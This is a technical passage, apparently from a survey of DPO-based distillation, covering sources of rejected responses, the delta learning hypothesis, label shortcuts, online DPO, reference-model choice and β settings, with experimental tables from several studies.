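The student's own mistakes seem the obvious choice for rejected responses, and *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a distillation method on this idea. The student first learns from the teacher's responses through SeqKD, then trains with DPO on fixed pairs of teacher and student responses. The student responses are sampled once from the base student, so training requires no further sampling. The method matched or beat fully on-policy distillation while running ten times faster and using 27% less memory. *SODA* attributes this to how closely the rejected responses match the student's own errors.

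*SODA* compared its method with on-policy training, not with other sources of rejected responses, so it couldn't test that explanation. Cai and colleagues tested it using the same two stages. Their students were Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. For code, each student first learned from GPT-4o's solutions to 75,752 problems. DPO then used 24,248 other problems, where the chosen response was a GPT-4o solution that passed the tests and the rejected response was a solution that failed at least one. The comparison varied only which model wrote the rejected solution.

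That model was a smaller model than the student, the original student, or the student after SeqKD. The student after SeqKD was also the reference model for DPO. The researchers also tried continuing SFT on the chosen solutions without using any rejected ones. The table gives the percentage of 5,000 new problems solved, averaged over four attempts, with the range across all the smaller Qwen2.5 models.

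| Student | After SeqKD | Continued SFT | DPO, smaller models' rejects | DPO, original student's rejects | DPO, rejects from the student after SeqKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.6 | 56.3 | 57.4–58.5 | 54.6 | 52.7 |
| 14B | 60.2 | 60.9 | 61.6–62.6 | 59.6 | 58.2 |
| 32B | 62.9 | 64.5 | 64.7–65.5 | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| 72B | 65.2 | 65.0 | 66.7–67.5 | 65.9 | 65.1 |

In all 18 pairings of a student with a smaller model, using the smaller model's responses as the rejected ones worked better than using either kind of reject written by the student itself. For the 7B and 14B students, DPO on their own mistakes was worse than no DPO.

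The advantage is smaller on other measures. The 32B student solved 74.4% to 76.1% of problems at least once in four attempts when trained with smaller models' rejected responses, and 76.0% when trained with rejected responses from the student after SeqKD. When the 72B student gave only its most likely answer, training with the original student's rejected responses worked as well as training with those from most of the smaller models. Smaller models' rejected responses therefore seem mainly to make the student more reliable on problems it can already solve sometimes.

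The mathematics results are also less clear-cut. These runs used correct DeepSeek-R1 solutions as the chosen responses and wrong answers as the rejected ones. At every student size, training with wrong answers from the best smaller model gave a higher MATH-500 score than training with the student's own. But with wrong answers from three of the four smaller Qwen models, the 72B student scored between 91.5% and 91.7%, just below the 91.8% it scored with its own. It did clearly better only with those from the 32B model, scoring 92.7%.

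Smaller models also take less compute to run, though the saving is smaller than their size suggests. Cai and colleagues estimate compute from the number of parameters and tokens, and by this measure generating rejects with the 0.5B model takes 4% as much as with the 14B model. In a timed run, however, the 0.5B model took 1.22 GPU hours, about half the 14B model's 2.37. The 0.5B model wrote much longer answers, and the 1.5B model took only 0.53 hours.

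To check that the source of the rejects caused the difference, the researchers also replaced a growing, randomly chosen share of the 14B student's original rejects with ones from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Share of rejects from the Llama model | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 59.73 |
| 25% | 61.58 |
| 50% | 62.04 |
| 75% | 62.67 |
| 100% | 63.28 |

Performance rose at every step, and about half the gain came from replacing the first quarter. The same happened with rejects from Qwen2.5-3B, which raised the score from 59.58% to 62.63%.

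### Why these rejects help

Cai and colleagues next ran three controls that altered the rejected solutions. In the first, they replaced every reject with gibberish of the same length. In the second, they moved real rejects to different problems, renaming the main function to fit and keeping only those that failed the new problem's tests. In the third, they shuffled the code tokens of these moved rejects, which kept the tokens but broke the syntax. For each student, they took the original rejects from the smaller Qwen model whose rejects had worked best.

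| Student | Continued SFT | Gibberish | Shuffled code | Rejects from other problems | Rejects from the same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.30 | 57.37 | 57.90 | 58.65 | 58.53 |
| 14B | 60.89 | 60.92 | 61.65 | 61.97 | 62.63 |
| 32B | 64.50 | 64.52 | 65.20 | 65.25 | 65.53 |
| 72B | 65.00 | 65.24 | 65.69 | 66.36 | 67.53 |

Gibberish rejects added little to continued SFT, except with the 7B student. Rejects from other problems did better than gibberish at every size, and even shuffled code kept 40% to 93% of that improvement. A large part of the benefit therefore can't come from showing the student a specific mistake on a specific problem. Neighbouring columns often differ by only a few tenths of a point, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single gap.

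At 7B, 14B and 32B, using gibberish as the rejected responses also worked better than using the original student's. The student's own mistakes were thus often worse to train against than meaningless text, and much of the advantage of using smaller models' rejected responses comes from avoiding this harm.

The paper gives an example of why mistakes close to the correct answer might teach less. Suppose a problem asks for the largest number in a list. One wrong solution returns the smallest number, and another returns the largest number but never anything below zero. Contrasting the correct solution with the first teaches the student to look for the maximum. The second solution already looks for the maximum, so contrasting the correct solution with it teaches the student only to drop the lower limit of zero. A student that has just learned from the teacher probably makes many mistakes of the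 second kind.

Such near misses should be likely under the reference model. Cai and colleagues tested whether a reject's likelihood matters. They had each source write eight candidates per problem and scored them by their average log-probability per token under the 14B student's reference model. For each problem, they chose one reject at random, one favouring low likelihood and one favouring high likelihood. They kept the problem only if all three rejects passed the same share of tests and had similar lengths. Low-likelihood rejects did better than high-likelihood ones for all five sources. The difference was largest with the 1.5B model, at 63.14% against 61.88%.

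Likelihood explains only part of the advantage, though. When the researchers favoured unlikely rejects from the original 14B student, the average log-probability per token was −0.363, the same as for randomly chosen rejects from the 3B model. Yet the student solved 59.9% of problems when trained with its own rejects and 62.9% when trained with the 3B model's. Something else about the smaller models' responses must account for those 3 points. Cai and colleagues also examined gradient size, reward margins and changes in likelihood during training, but none consistently predicted which source would work best.

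### Likely or unlikely rejects

*Don't Discard Your Rollouts* seems to give the opposite advice. It reuses solutions that a teacher wrote during its own reinforcement learning. For each problem, it pairs the correct solution that has the highest average log-probability under the teacher with the incorrect solution that does, using log-probabilities recorded when the teacher wrote them. This is meant to find solutions that suit the student, since solutions that are likely under the teacher tend to be likely under the student too.

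With DPO, this rule beat random selection by an average of 1.7 points on MATH-500. But the rule changes both the chosen and the rejected responses, so the gain could come entirely from the chosen ones. The same rule improved SFT, which uses no rejected responses, by 1.5 points. If the two gains can be compared directly, selecting high-probability rejected responses contributed little.

The two studies also measured likelihood under different models. Cai and colleagues used the student's reference model, after it had already learned from the teacher. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* used the teacher, and in this comparison its students went straight to DPO. Almost everything the teacher writes may be too unfamiliar to such a student, so a more likely reject could help. The results are therefore compatible, even though the two rules for picking rejects conflict. Only Cai and colleagues varied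 the rejects and nothing else, so their evidence about rejects is much stronger. There is still good reason to prefer a chosen response that is likely under the student.

### Learning from two weak responses

The chosen response may not need to be very good if the student learns from the difference between the two responses. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) proposes that a student can improve from pairs in which both responses are worse than what it already writes, as long as one is better than the other.

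They first tested this with bold section headings, which are easy to count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 per response. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen response and two in the rejected one raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. This is the amplification described above, and it went far beyond anything in the training data. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses lowered the average to 1.1, and using pairs with three headings in both responses left it nearly unchanged at 6.1.

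The same approach worked for general ability. The preference data for Tülu 3 came from strong models, and GPT-4o scored the responses at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter student but took every chosen response from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Training on these pairs raised the student's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, while training on the original data raised it to 63.0. Qwen 2.5 3B itself scored only 57.5.

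Here the larger model's response is labelled as the preferred one. These labels agreed with GPT-4o's judgement on 80.5% of pairs. Relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o gave an average of 62.9, which was no improvement.

Geng and colleagues also prove that this can work for a simple classifier. Its weights form a vector, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between this vector and the ideal one. The cosine of that angle is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that guesses at random. Suppose the student has a cosine of 0.6 and two teachers have cosines of 0.3 and 0.1. Imitating either teacher would make the student worse. But training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves its vector along the difference between the two teachers' vectors, each scaled to length 1. The part of this difference in the ideal direction is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the student improves. The rest is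 noise, which with enough dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the student's own errors and does little harm if training stops in time.

Geng and colleagues trained the same student on responses from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Results improved as the quality gap between the paired responses grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Chosen responses from the 1.5B model, which is much weaker than the student, helped less than the gap predicted. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model made the student worse. Both responses in those pairs were far better than the student's own, and training made the student less likely to produce either. The researchers suspect that the student was learning to avoid good responses.

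*Olmo 3* (2025), which presents a family of fully open models, used the idea for its reasoning model. Further SFT on Qwen3 32B's reasoning made the model worse, which suggests that the model had little left to learn by imitating it. Pairing the same responses with much worse ones still gave a useful training signal for DPO. Unlike in the Tülu experiment, the chosen responses came from a strong model, so this is closer to ordinary distillation.

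Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested the hypothesis on reasoning with an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron student. Pairing responses from a 7B and a 3B model, without checking the answers, worked about as well as pairing correct and incorrect DeepSeek-R1 solutions. The researchers then kept the 3B model for the rejected responses and used increasingly strong models for the chosen ones. As the chosen responses came from stronger models, scores in science and code rose steadily, but mathematics scores hardly changed, even though all the training problems were mathematical.

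Lee and colleagues got their most surprising result when they formed pairs from a single model's responses in all four combinations of right and wrong answers. The student's mathematics score rose from 71.1% before training to between 71.9% and 73.0% afterwards, even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one right. They conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning, not in the final answer. That doesn't explain the gain from the reversed pairs very well, since a response with a wrong answer usually has worse reasoning too. Some of these small gains may come from DPO training in general rather than from the preference.

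Selecting pairs by reasoning quality still seems useful. GPT-OSS-120b rated each solution on five aspects of its reasoning, and the researchers kept the pairs whose ratings differed most. The student did at least as well when trained on 5,000 of these pairs as when trained on all 16,500. The most consistently useful aspect was whether each step followed from the one before.

### When the source gives the label away

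Using one fixed pair of models has a drawback, because any habit that separates them also separates chosen from rejected. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well such a habit predicts the label. If the two models show it in shares p_c and p_r of their responses, someone who looks only at this habit can guess the label with accuracy

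1/2 + |p_c − p_r| / 2

Suppose one model writes every preferred response and another writes every rejected one, and they use bold type in 60% and 30% of their responses. Choosing the response with bold type, and guessing when both or neither have it, would then identify the preferred response 65% of the time. More data doesn't help, because every pair has the same bias. If many models write the responses and each model's responses can be either preferred or rejected, their habits partly cancel out. They don't cancel completely if better models also tend to share a habit, such as writing longer answers.

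Curci and colleagues tested this with preference data made for a small Olmo 2 model, in which a judge model had ranked responses from many models. They then generated new responses to the same prompts using pairs of models, one larger and one smaller, from the same family. Training on the original data raised the Olmo student's average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training on the new data lowered it by an average of 0.14 points across several pairs. Six other students also improved with the original data, but when trained on responses from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, three got worse and the rest gained much less or nothing.

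Shortcuts were easy to find in the new data. With Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, the chosen response was longer in 82% of pairs, compared with 55% in the original data. On school mathematics problems, a simple classifier given only formatting distinguished one pair of models perfectly and another fairly well. During training, reward accuracy was about 27 points higher than with the original data, but the students' benchmark results were worse.

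The comparison with the original data changes both the number of models and the use of a judge. Curci and colleagues therefore also drew responses from nine models without a judge, preferring the response from the model with better benchmark scores. Compared with single pairs, this raised the average gain from 0.55 to 1.45 points for Qwen2 1.5B and from 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma 2 2B, but did not help Mistral 7B. The results were still well below those with the judge, so using a variety of models seems to help but doesn't replace judging each pair.

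Nobody has isolated why single pairs worked so well for Geng and colleagues and so poorly here. The two studies used different students and mostly different pairs of models. Shortcuts don't always do damage. Cai and colleagues' best pairs set GPT-4o against a very small model, and the two must be easy to tell apart. But their tests only checked whether code ran correctly, so a change in style wouldn't lower the student's score. In open-ended chat, where a judge may reward length or formatting, it would be harder to notice that a student had learned little beyond those features.

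These shortcuts can seriously weaken safety training. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of building pairs that teach a student to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training). Pairs made only from the student's own responses gave the best protection. Using a stronger model's response as chosen and the student's as rejected was especially harmful. The loss fell quickly with these pairs, but the students remained easy to jailbreak, probably because they had learned to recognize the stronger model's style instead of what made a response safe. The choice of method made little difference to results on general tasks.

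*More is Less* warns against mixing responses from different models, and Curci and colleagues recommend it, but their findings are compatible. Problems arise when knowing which model wrote a response is enough to guess its label. This is nearly always true when a teacher's response is paired with a student's, but much less so when one model writes both responses or a judge ranks responses from a large pool.

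### Fresh responses in repeated rounds

Pairs sampled from the student are on-policy only at the start of training. As the student changes, the pairs no longer match the responses it would write, and they don't show any new faults that training introduces. To address this, iterative DPO trains in rounds, as in Tsai and colleagues' experiments, and the updated student writes new responses for each round. If each round lasts only one or a few training steps, the method is called online DPO.

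Lanchantin and colleagues' comparison of offline and online DPO showed that the potential benefit is large. For general instructions, a reward model judged the responses, so the comparison doesn't show that repeated labelling by a teacher would help as much.

Fresh samples add less if they serve only as rejects. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* examines a simplified case in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the student keeps writing new rejected ones, and finds that this amounts to SFT on the chosen responses. The formula for the best policy shows roughly why. If the rejects always come from the current student, π_l equals π, and solving for π gives

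π(y|x) ∝ π_w(y|x)^(1/(1+β)) × π_ref(y|x)^(β/(1+β))

With β = 0.1, the exponents are 0.91 and 0.09, so training settles close to π_w, which is also the target of SFT. As the student approaches the chosen source, the chosen and rejected responses in each pair become alike, leaving no difference for training to amplify. To improve beyond that source, the student needs a judge that can also pick the student's own best responses as chosen.

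That judge has to be available throughout training. With 20,000 prompts, eight responses per prompt and three rounds, a teacher would evaluate 480,000 responses. Sampling also takes time, and in online training the student may have to wait for the teacher's labels before each step.

Kou and colleagues avoid most of the teacher's work by asking it for only one response per prompt, or 20,000 in this example. The student sees the teacher's response as an example of a good answer and scores both that response and its own samples. The differences between the samples' scores and the teacher's score become graded preferences among the samples. The method did better than having the teacher judge the samples, using the same number of teacher queries or fewer. They prove that the graded preferences keep the order of the student's scores, but not that the scores are right. A student that judges poorly,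 like the Mistral model in Zhou and colleagues' study, could still learn from wrong preferences.

Large developers can train a separate judge instead. Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Ministral 3*, describe how Mistral AI did this for a family of open models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The students first learn from the token probabilities of a larger model, Mistral Medium 3. In the online DPO stage that follows, the current student writes two responses to each prompt, and a reward model estimates the probability p that the first is better. The loss uses this probability in place of a hard label. If m is the margin of the first response over the second, such a loss has the form

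−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m)

For p = 0.7, the loss is lowest when m is log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, so training on an uncertain label no longer increases m without limit. The developers also adjusted the reward model's probabilities to make them better calibrated.

The developers report that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than either SFT or offline DPO. It was particularly useful against responses that never end. Any response in which the student got stuck in a loop automatically counted as the loser, which is possible only if the data contain the student's current faults. The developers also let the student run tools while writing its responses, which improved its tool use.

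For the reasoning versions, online DPO came last, after reinforcement learning on problems and general tasks. The reward model received only the final answers, without the reasoning before them. This stage clearly improved the 8B and 14B models on chat benchmarks. The 3B model improved little on these benchmarks but did better in the company's own human evaluations.

The student can also pick up the teacher's preferences before DPO. The Ministral developers compared two versions of Mistral Medium 3 as the teacher for SFT, one with preference training and one without. Students of the preference-trained version were always substantially better, and they kept this lead after their own preference training.

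## Choosing the reference model and running the training

Once the preference pairs exist, DPO runs much like ordinary supervised training, except that it also needs a frozen reference model. The code is short, but it is harder to decide what the student should learn before DPO, which model to use as the reference, and how far to let the student move from it.

### The procedure

Training starts with SFT. The trainer then freezes a copy of the fine-tuned student as the reference model and runs it over every pair to get the log-probabilities of both responses. In offline training, neither the reference model nor the pairs change, so one pass is enough. The trainer stores two numbers per pair, which take less than a megabyte for 60,000 pairs, and can then unload the reference model from memory. After that, each step computes the student's log-probabilities for a batch of pairs, computes the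 loss and updates the student.

```
student   = fine_tune(base_model, sft_data)
reference = frozen_copy(student)

for each pair (x, y_w, y_l):
    ref_w = logprob(reference, x, y_w)
    ref_l = logprob(reference, x, y_l)
    store ref_w and ref_l with the pair

for each epoch:
    for each batch of pairs:
        for each pair in the batch:
            change_w = logprob(student, x, y_w) - ref_w
            change_l = logprob(student, x, y_l) - ref_l
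            loss = -log(sigmoid(beta * (change_w - change_l)))
        update the student to lower the average loss
    evaluate the student on held-out pairs
    evaluate new responses that the student writes
```

The function `logprob` sums the log-probabilities of the response tokens and leaves out the prompt. The stored reference log-probabilities are valid only for exactly the same text, so a trainer who changes the chat format or the length limit has to compute them again. Online DPO generates its responses during training, so it can't compute these values in advance and keeps the reference model in memory.

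### Why the reference is not the teacher

The reference model is normally a copy of the student as it was before preference training. It is meant to keep the student from losing what it could already do. Because the two start out identical, every implicit reward begins at zero and then measures only what preference training has changed.

The teacher usually isn't a better reference for a small student, even though the student is supposed to become more like it. With the teacher as the reference, the best policy would be the teacher's distribution shifted further towards high-reward responses, which a small student usually can't represent. The loss also wouldn't reliably move the student towards that policy, because it depends only on the difference between the two responses in each pair.

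Using the teacher as the reference would also distort how much the student learns from each pair. Suppose β is 0.1 and the student gives the chosen response a log-probability of −110 and the rejected one −105. If the teacher's log-probabilities are −60 and −80, the margin starts at −2.5 and the pair has a gradient weight of 0.92. If they are −80 and −60, the margin starts at 1.5 and the weight is 0.18. The student favors the rejected response equally in both cases, but training would largely ignore the second pair, where the teacher is also more likely to write the rejected response. With a copy of the student as the reference, both pairs start with a weight of 0.5. Using the teacher may also be impossible, because many proprietary models don't provide the log-probability of a given text.

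In iterative DPO, trainers often replace the reference with the latest student at the start of each round, as Tsai and colleagues did. This lets the student move further from the original model than it could with a fixed reference and the same β. If π_0 is the original student and the reward r stays the same, the best policy after one round is proportional to π_0 exp(r/β). With that policy as the next reference, the best policy after two rounds is proportional to π_0 exp(2r/β). Three rounds with β = 0.1 therefore have the same best policy as a single round with β ≈ 0.033.

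### When other models wrote the pairs

Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO with pairs sampled from the reference model. The responses in public preference datasets usually come from other models, and the student may assign very low probability to both responses in a pair. If the SFT model that produced the responses is available, Rafailov and colleagues use it as the reference. If not, they advise fine-tuning the student on the chosen responses and using the result as both the starting point and the reference. This brings the reference closer to the unknown source of the responses.

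They followed this advice in their dialogue experiment, where an unidentified large model had written the responses, by fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B on the chosen responses before running DPO. For summarization, they already had an SFT model similar to the one that had produced the preference data. Further SFT on the chosen summaries didn't significantly improve that model, while DPO did, so fine-tuning on the chosen responses prepares a model for DPO but doesn't replace it.

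### The Zephyr recipe

Zephyr was the first complete recipe for using DPO to train a student on a teacher's preferences. Tunstall and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, which they considered the best base model of its size in 2023. They ran SFT on UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million conversations generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The researchers first trained the student on all of UltraChat. It made capitalization mistakes and began answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The researchers fixed the capitalization with simple rules, filtered out the unhelpful answers and kept about 200,000 conversations. They trained the final model on these for one epoch, in batches of 512, with a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵.

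DPO training used the pairs built from UltraFeedback, with the student after SFT as the reference model. It used a β of 0.1, a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a batch size of 32, and made three passes through the pairs. A typical run took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs.

Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 rates answers to questions and their follow-ups on a scale of 1 to 10. Llama 2 Chat, a 70-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF on human preferences, scored 6.86. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 7.94 and GPT-4 scored 8.99. On the original AlpacaEval, which doesn't correct for length, GPT-4 chose Zephyr's responses over those of an older OpenAI model 90.6% of the time.

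GPT-4 labelled the training pairs and also judged the benchmarks. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 is biased towards long answers and towards models distilled from it. Zephyr was also much weaker than the proprietary models in mathematics and coding, and the recipe did not address safety.

To see which steps mattered, the researchers trained Mistral 7B in four ways, with one epoch for each step.

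| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8 |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.7 |
| SFT on UltraChat, then SFT on the best UltraFeedback responses | 6.19 | 78.5 |
| SFT on UltraChat, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1 |

In Tunstall and colleagues' experiments, the model trained only with DPO did far worse than the one trained only with SFT. They conclude that without SFT the model can't learn from feedback at all, but the comparison doesn't include a score for the original Mistral model, so it doesn't show whether DPO alone improved it. Much of the problem may have been formatting. In their example, the model trained only with DPO answered a riddle correctly, then kept printing the markers that separate turns in a chat. Both responses in a preference pair follow the same chat format, so the difference between them probably teaches the student little about the format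 or when to stop. SFT trains the student directly on the tokens that mark turns and end a response.

The second round of SFT lowered both scores, while DPO on pairs from the same dataset raised the MT-Bench score from 6.64 to 7.00, so the rejected responses seem to have been useful. But DPO gained only 0.4 points on AlpacaEval, well within the standard error of about 1.2. Tunstall and colleagues describe this as a large improvement on both benchmarks, which the AlpacaEval figures don't support. AlpacaEval improved more clearly with the final model, which was trained for longer. The experiment also doesn't test the original paper's advice, because the researchers didn't run DPO after the second round of SFT.

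After one epoch of DPO, the student ranked almost all of its training pairs correctly, which is normally a sign of overfitting. More DPO epochs still improved its benchmark scores, as long as it had had only one epoch of SFT. After more SFT epochs, longer DPO training made the student worse.

### Students that find the teacher's responses unlikely

Zephyr shows that a raw model needs SFT, but not how that need varies between students. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* provides evidence from five base models with 1.2 to 4 billion parameters. Its data are solutions that the teachers produced during their reinforcement learning. Developers usually discard these and generate new ones from the finished teacher.

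One of the teachers, Qwen3-4B, produced 239,592 solutions while training with GRPO on 12,000 mathematics problems, and an automatic checker marked each solution right or wrong. The teacher solved 10,897 of the problems at least once. For 519 of these, all its solutions were correct. The other 10,378 had both correct and incorrect solutions, so each provided one preference pair.

The comparison used SFT on one correct solution to each of the 10,897 problems, and DPO on the 10,378 pairs. A two-stage version started with a short SFT warm-up on only the 519 problems that the teacher always solved, then ran DPO on the pairs, starting from the resulting student. The table gives the average accuracy over four sets of math problems: MATH-500, GSM8K, AMC and AIME.

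| Student | Before training | SFT | DPO | Warm start only | Warm start, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 25.9 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 36.8 | 37.5 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 40.4 | 41.0 | 45.0 | 41.2 | 44.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.7 | 15.7 | 1.9 | 13.8 | 13.6 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 23.5 | 33.6 | 33.5 | 35.0 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8 | 57.0 | 56.6 | 56.1 | 57.8 |

DPO did clearly better than SFT for SmolLM3 and about as well for three other students, but it barely improved Gemma. On MATH-500 alone, DPO beat SFT for every student except Gemma, which scored 4.3% with DPO and 20.8% with SFT. Gemma also gave the correct solutions the lowest average log-probability per token. With a second teacher, Qwen3-8B, which had trained on a broader set of competition problems, LFM2.5 also did worse with DPO than with SFT. LFM2.5 had the next-lowest log-probability, and it scored 46.9% on MATH-500 with DPO and 52.2%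 with SFT.

This can happen because a pair's weight shrinks as its margin grows. Suppose a correct solution has 300 tokens and the student gives it an average log-probability of −3 per token, or −900 in total. With β = 0.1, raising that total by 10 and lowering the incorrect solution's by 10 produces a margin of 2. The pair's weight has then dropped from 0.5 to 0.12, but the correct solution's average is still −2.97 per token, so the student is hardly more likely to write anything like it. SFT has no weight that shrinks with the margin, so it keeps raising the correct solution's probability.

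This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation across five students. Gemma could solve almost none of the problems before training, so its general weakness in mathematics could be the cause instead.

The warm start raised Gemma's MATH-500 score after DPO from 4.3% to 17.1%. Judging by the averages in the table, the warm start accounted for all of the improvement, since Gemma averaged 13.8% with the warm start alone and 13.6% after DPO. SFT on the full set of problems did better than either. For such a student, SFT prevents DPO from failing but doesn't necessarily make DPO worthwhile.

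A variant with randomly selected solutions follows the advice of Rafailov and colleagues more closely, because its SFT stage includes correct solutions to the problems in the pairs. In this variant, Gemma averaged 3.9% with DPO alone, 14.0% with SFT alone and 14.9% with both. LFM2.5 averaged 27.6%, 32.8% and 32.4%, in the same order. Adding DPO after SFT helped other students more, raising Qwen2.5-1.5B from 33.4% to 38.0% and SmolLM3 from 41.5% to 44.8%.

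These results come from one training run per configuration, so differences of a point or less mean little. The study also used MATH-500 to choose each run's checkpoint, so the scores on that benchmark are probably slightly too high.

DPO without a warm start was also more sensitive to other settings. The main runs limited each training sequence to 2,048 tokens. Raising the limit to 4,096 lowered the scores of DPO alone, especially for the Qwen students and LFM2.5, while most of the two-stage results stayed about the same. The runs with the higher limit kept the hyperparameters from the main runs, so tuning might have reduced the drop.

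Across both mathematics teachers and all students, the two-stage method averaged 0.37 points less than SFT on solutions newly generated by the finished teacher, a difference that could be chance. In Python coding, with four students, it averaged 0.89 points more, which could also be chance. Reusing old solutions therefore sacrificed little accuracy, and it avoided generating 58 million teacher tokens for mathematics and 18 million for coding. Gemma was an exception with the first teacher, scoring 23.2% on MATH-500 with the new solutions and 17.1% with the two-stage method.

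A trainer can check for this problem before training. The reference pass already computes the log-probabilities of the chosen responses, and dividing each by the response's number of tokens gives the average per token. There is no established threshold, but a student with much lower averages than comparable models is a good candidate for more SFT.

### Students that already follow instructions

Many distillation projects start from a model already trained to follow instructions. In *Retrieval-Feedback-Driven Distillation and Preference Alignment for Efficient LLM-based Query Expansion*, Li and Zhou (2026) tested DPO with and without SFT on such a student, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The student had to write a short passage answering a search query. Adding the passage to the query gives a keyword search engine more words to match.

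For each training query, the teacher, a DeepSeek model with 685 billion parameters, wrote one passage with examples in its prompt and one without. Li and Zhou ran a search with each passage and scored the ranking of the first ten results with nDCG@10, a standard measure. The passage with the higher score became the chosen response if the scores differed by at least 0.01, so the preference came from the search results rather than from the teacher. The table shows the students' scores on three English test sets and one Chinese one, multiplied by 100.

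| Test set | Before training | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC DL19 | 61.6 | 64.1 | 62.9 | 65.4 |
| TREC DL20 | 54.8 | 58.0 | 58.5 | 59.2 |
| TREC DL21 | 51.9 | 52.7 | 55.6 | 56.3 |
| MIRACL (Chinese) | 33.0 | 32.5 | 32.6 | 33.7 |

DPO alone improved the student on the English test sets, with no sign of the collapse seen in the Zephyr experiment. SFT followed by DPO had the highest score on every test set, but its lead over DPO alone was not statistically significant on any of them. The English sets have only about 50 queries each, so a real difference could easily go undetected. If the student can already answer queries and end its responses at the right point, SFT before DPO seems helpful but not essential.

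Li and Zhou also made the unusual choice of using the original Qwen model, before SFT, as the reference, so the student and the reference already differed when DPO began. The implicit reward then measures the combined effect of SFT and DPO, and the first loss need not be 0.693. Because SFT had trained the student on both of the teacher's passages, much of the effect of SFT probably cancels out of the margin.

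This choice is convenient with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The student and the reference can share the frozen weights, and only the student uses the additional ones. But Li and Zhou didn't compare this reference with the usual one, so their results don't show which is better.

### Typical settings

The table compares the main DPO settings in these studies with those that Cai and colleagues used for code in their 2026 comparison of rejected responses.

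| Study | Student size | β | Peak learning rate | Pairs per update | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | up to 6B | 0.1 (0.5 for summaries) | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 64 | no default given |
| Tunstall and colleagues | 7B | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 32 | 3 |
| Cai and colleagues | 7B–72B | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 256 | 1 |
| *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, mathematics | 1.2B–4B | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 256 | 2 |
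| Li and Zhou | 4B | 0.05 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 | 2 |

Rafailov and colleagues used the RMSprop optimizer. The later studies all used AdamW, with a lower learning rate for DPO than for SFT. The rate was 40 times lower for Zephyr, 10 times lower for Cai and colleagues and for Li and Zhou, and at least 2 times lower in *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*.

Zephyr was trained with the same β and peak learning rate as Cai and colleagues' students, but for far more updates. Zephyr's three passes over about 64,000 pairs in batches of 32 make roughly 6,000 updates, while the students' single pass over 24,248 pairs in batches of 256 makes about 95. AdamW limits how far each weight moves in a single update, roughly in proportion to the learning rate, so Zephyr could move much further from its reference. Reproducing a DPO baseline therefore requires knowing the number of pairs, the batch size and the number of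 epochs as well as β.

### What β changes

A lower β lets the student move further from the reference model, and a higher β keeps it closer. Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5 in their film review experiment, and the effect of β varies greatly over that range. If one response's reward is 1 higher than another's, the best policy multiplies the reference model's ratio of their probabilities by exp(1/β), which is about 485 million at β = 0.05 but only 1.2 at β = 5.

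The effect is smaller in practice, because training stops well short of such extremes. RMSprop and AdamW also divide each update by the recent size of the gradients. This cancels most of β's effect on the gradient's scale, so β mainly affects how soon a pair's weight shrinks. A higher β or fewer updates may help if the student starts writing strangely, and a lower β or more training may help if it barely changes.

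The right β also depends on how consistent the labels are. Labels from a teacher that judges similar pairs the same way almost every time imply larger reward differences than labels from a group of people who often disagree. At the same β, fitting the teacher's labels therefore requires moving the student further from the reference model. By this reasoning, a β that works well with human labels may be too low for labels from a consistent teacher.

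The popularity of β = 0.1 is weak evidence that it is the best value. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.5 for summarization and say they did little to tune β, so DPO might have done better with another value. The three 2026 studies in the table each used the same β in all the DPO runs they compared, so their results show that 0.1 and 0.05 can work, but not how much a different value would have changed the outcome.

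Values of β from methods that average over length are on a different scale. SimPO, for example, uses the reward

(β / |y|) log π_θ(y|x)

where |y| is the number of tokens in the response. A β of 10 looks a hundred times stronger than DPO's 0.1. But for a response of 200 tokens, raising the total log-probability by 1 adds 10/200 = 0.05 to this reward, compared with 0.1 in DPO. For a response of 20 tokens it adds 0.5. No single conversion works for all lengths. SimPO also has no reference model, so its β doesn't set how strongly the student is tied to one.

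## How training goes wrong and what the logs show

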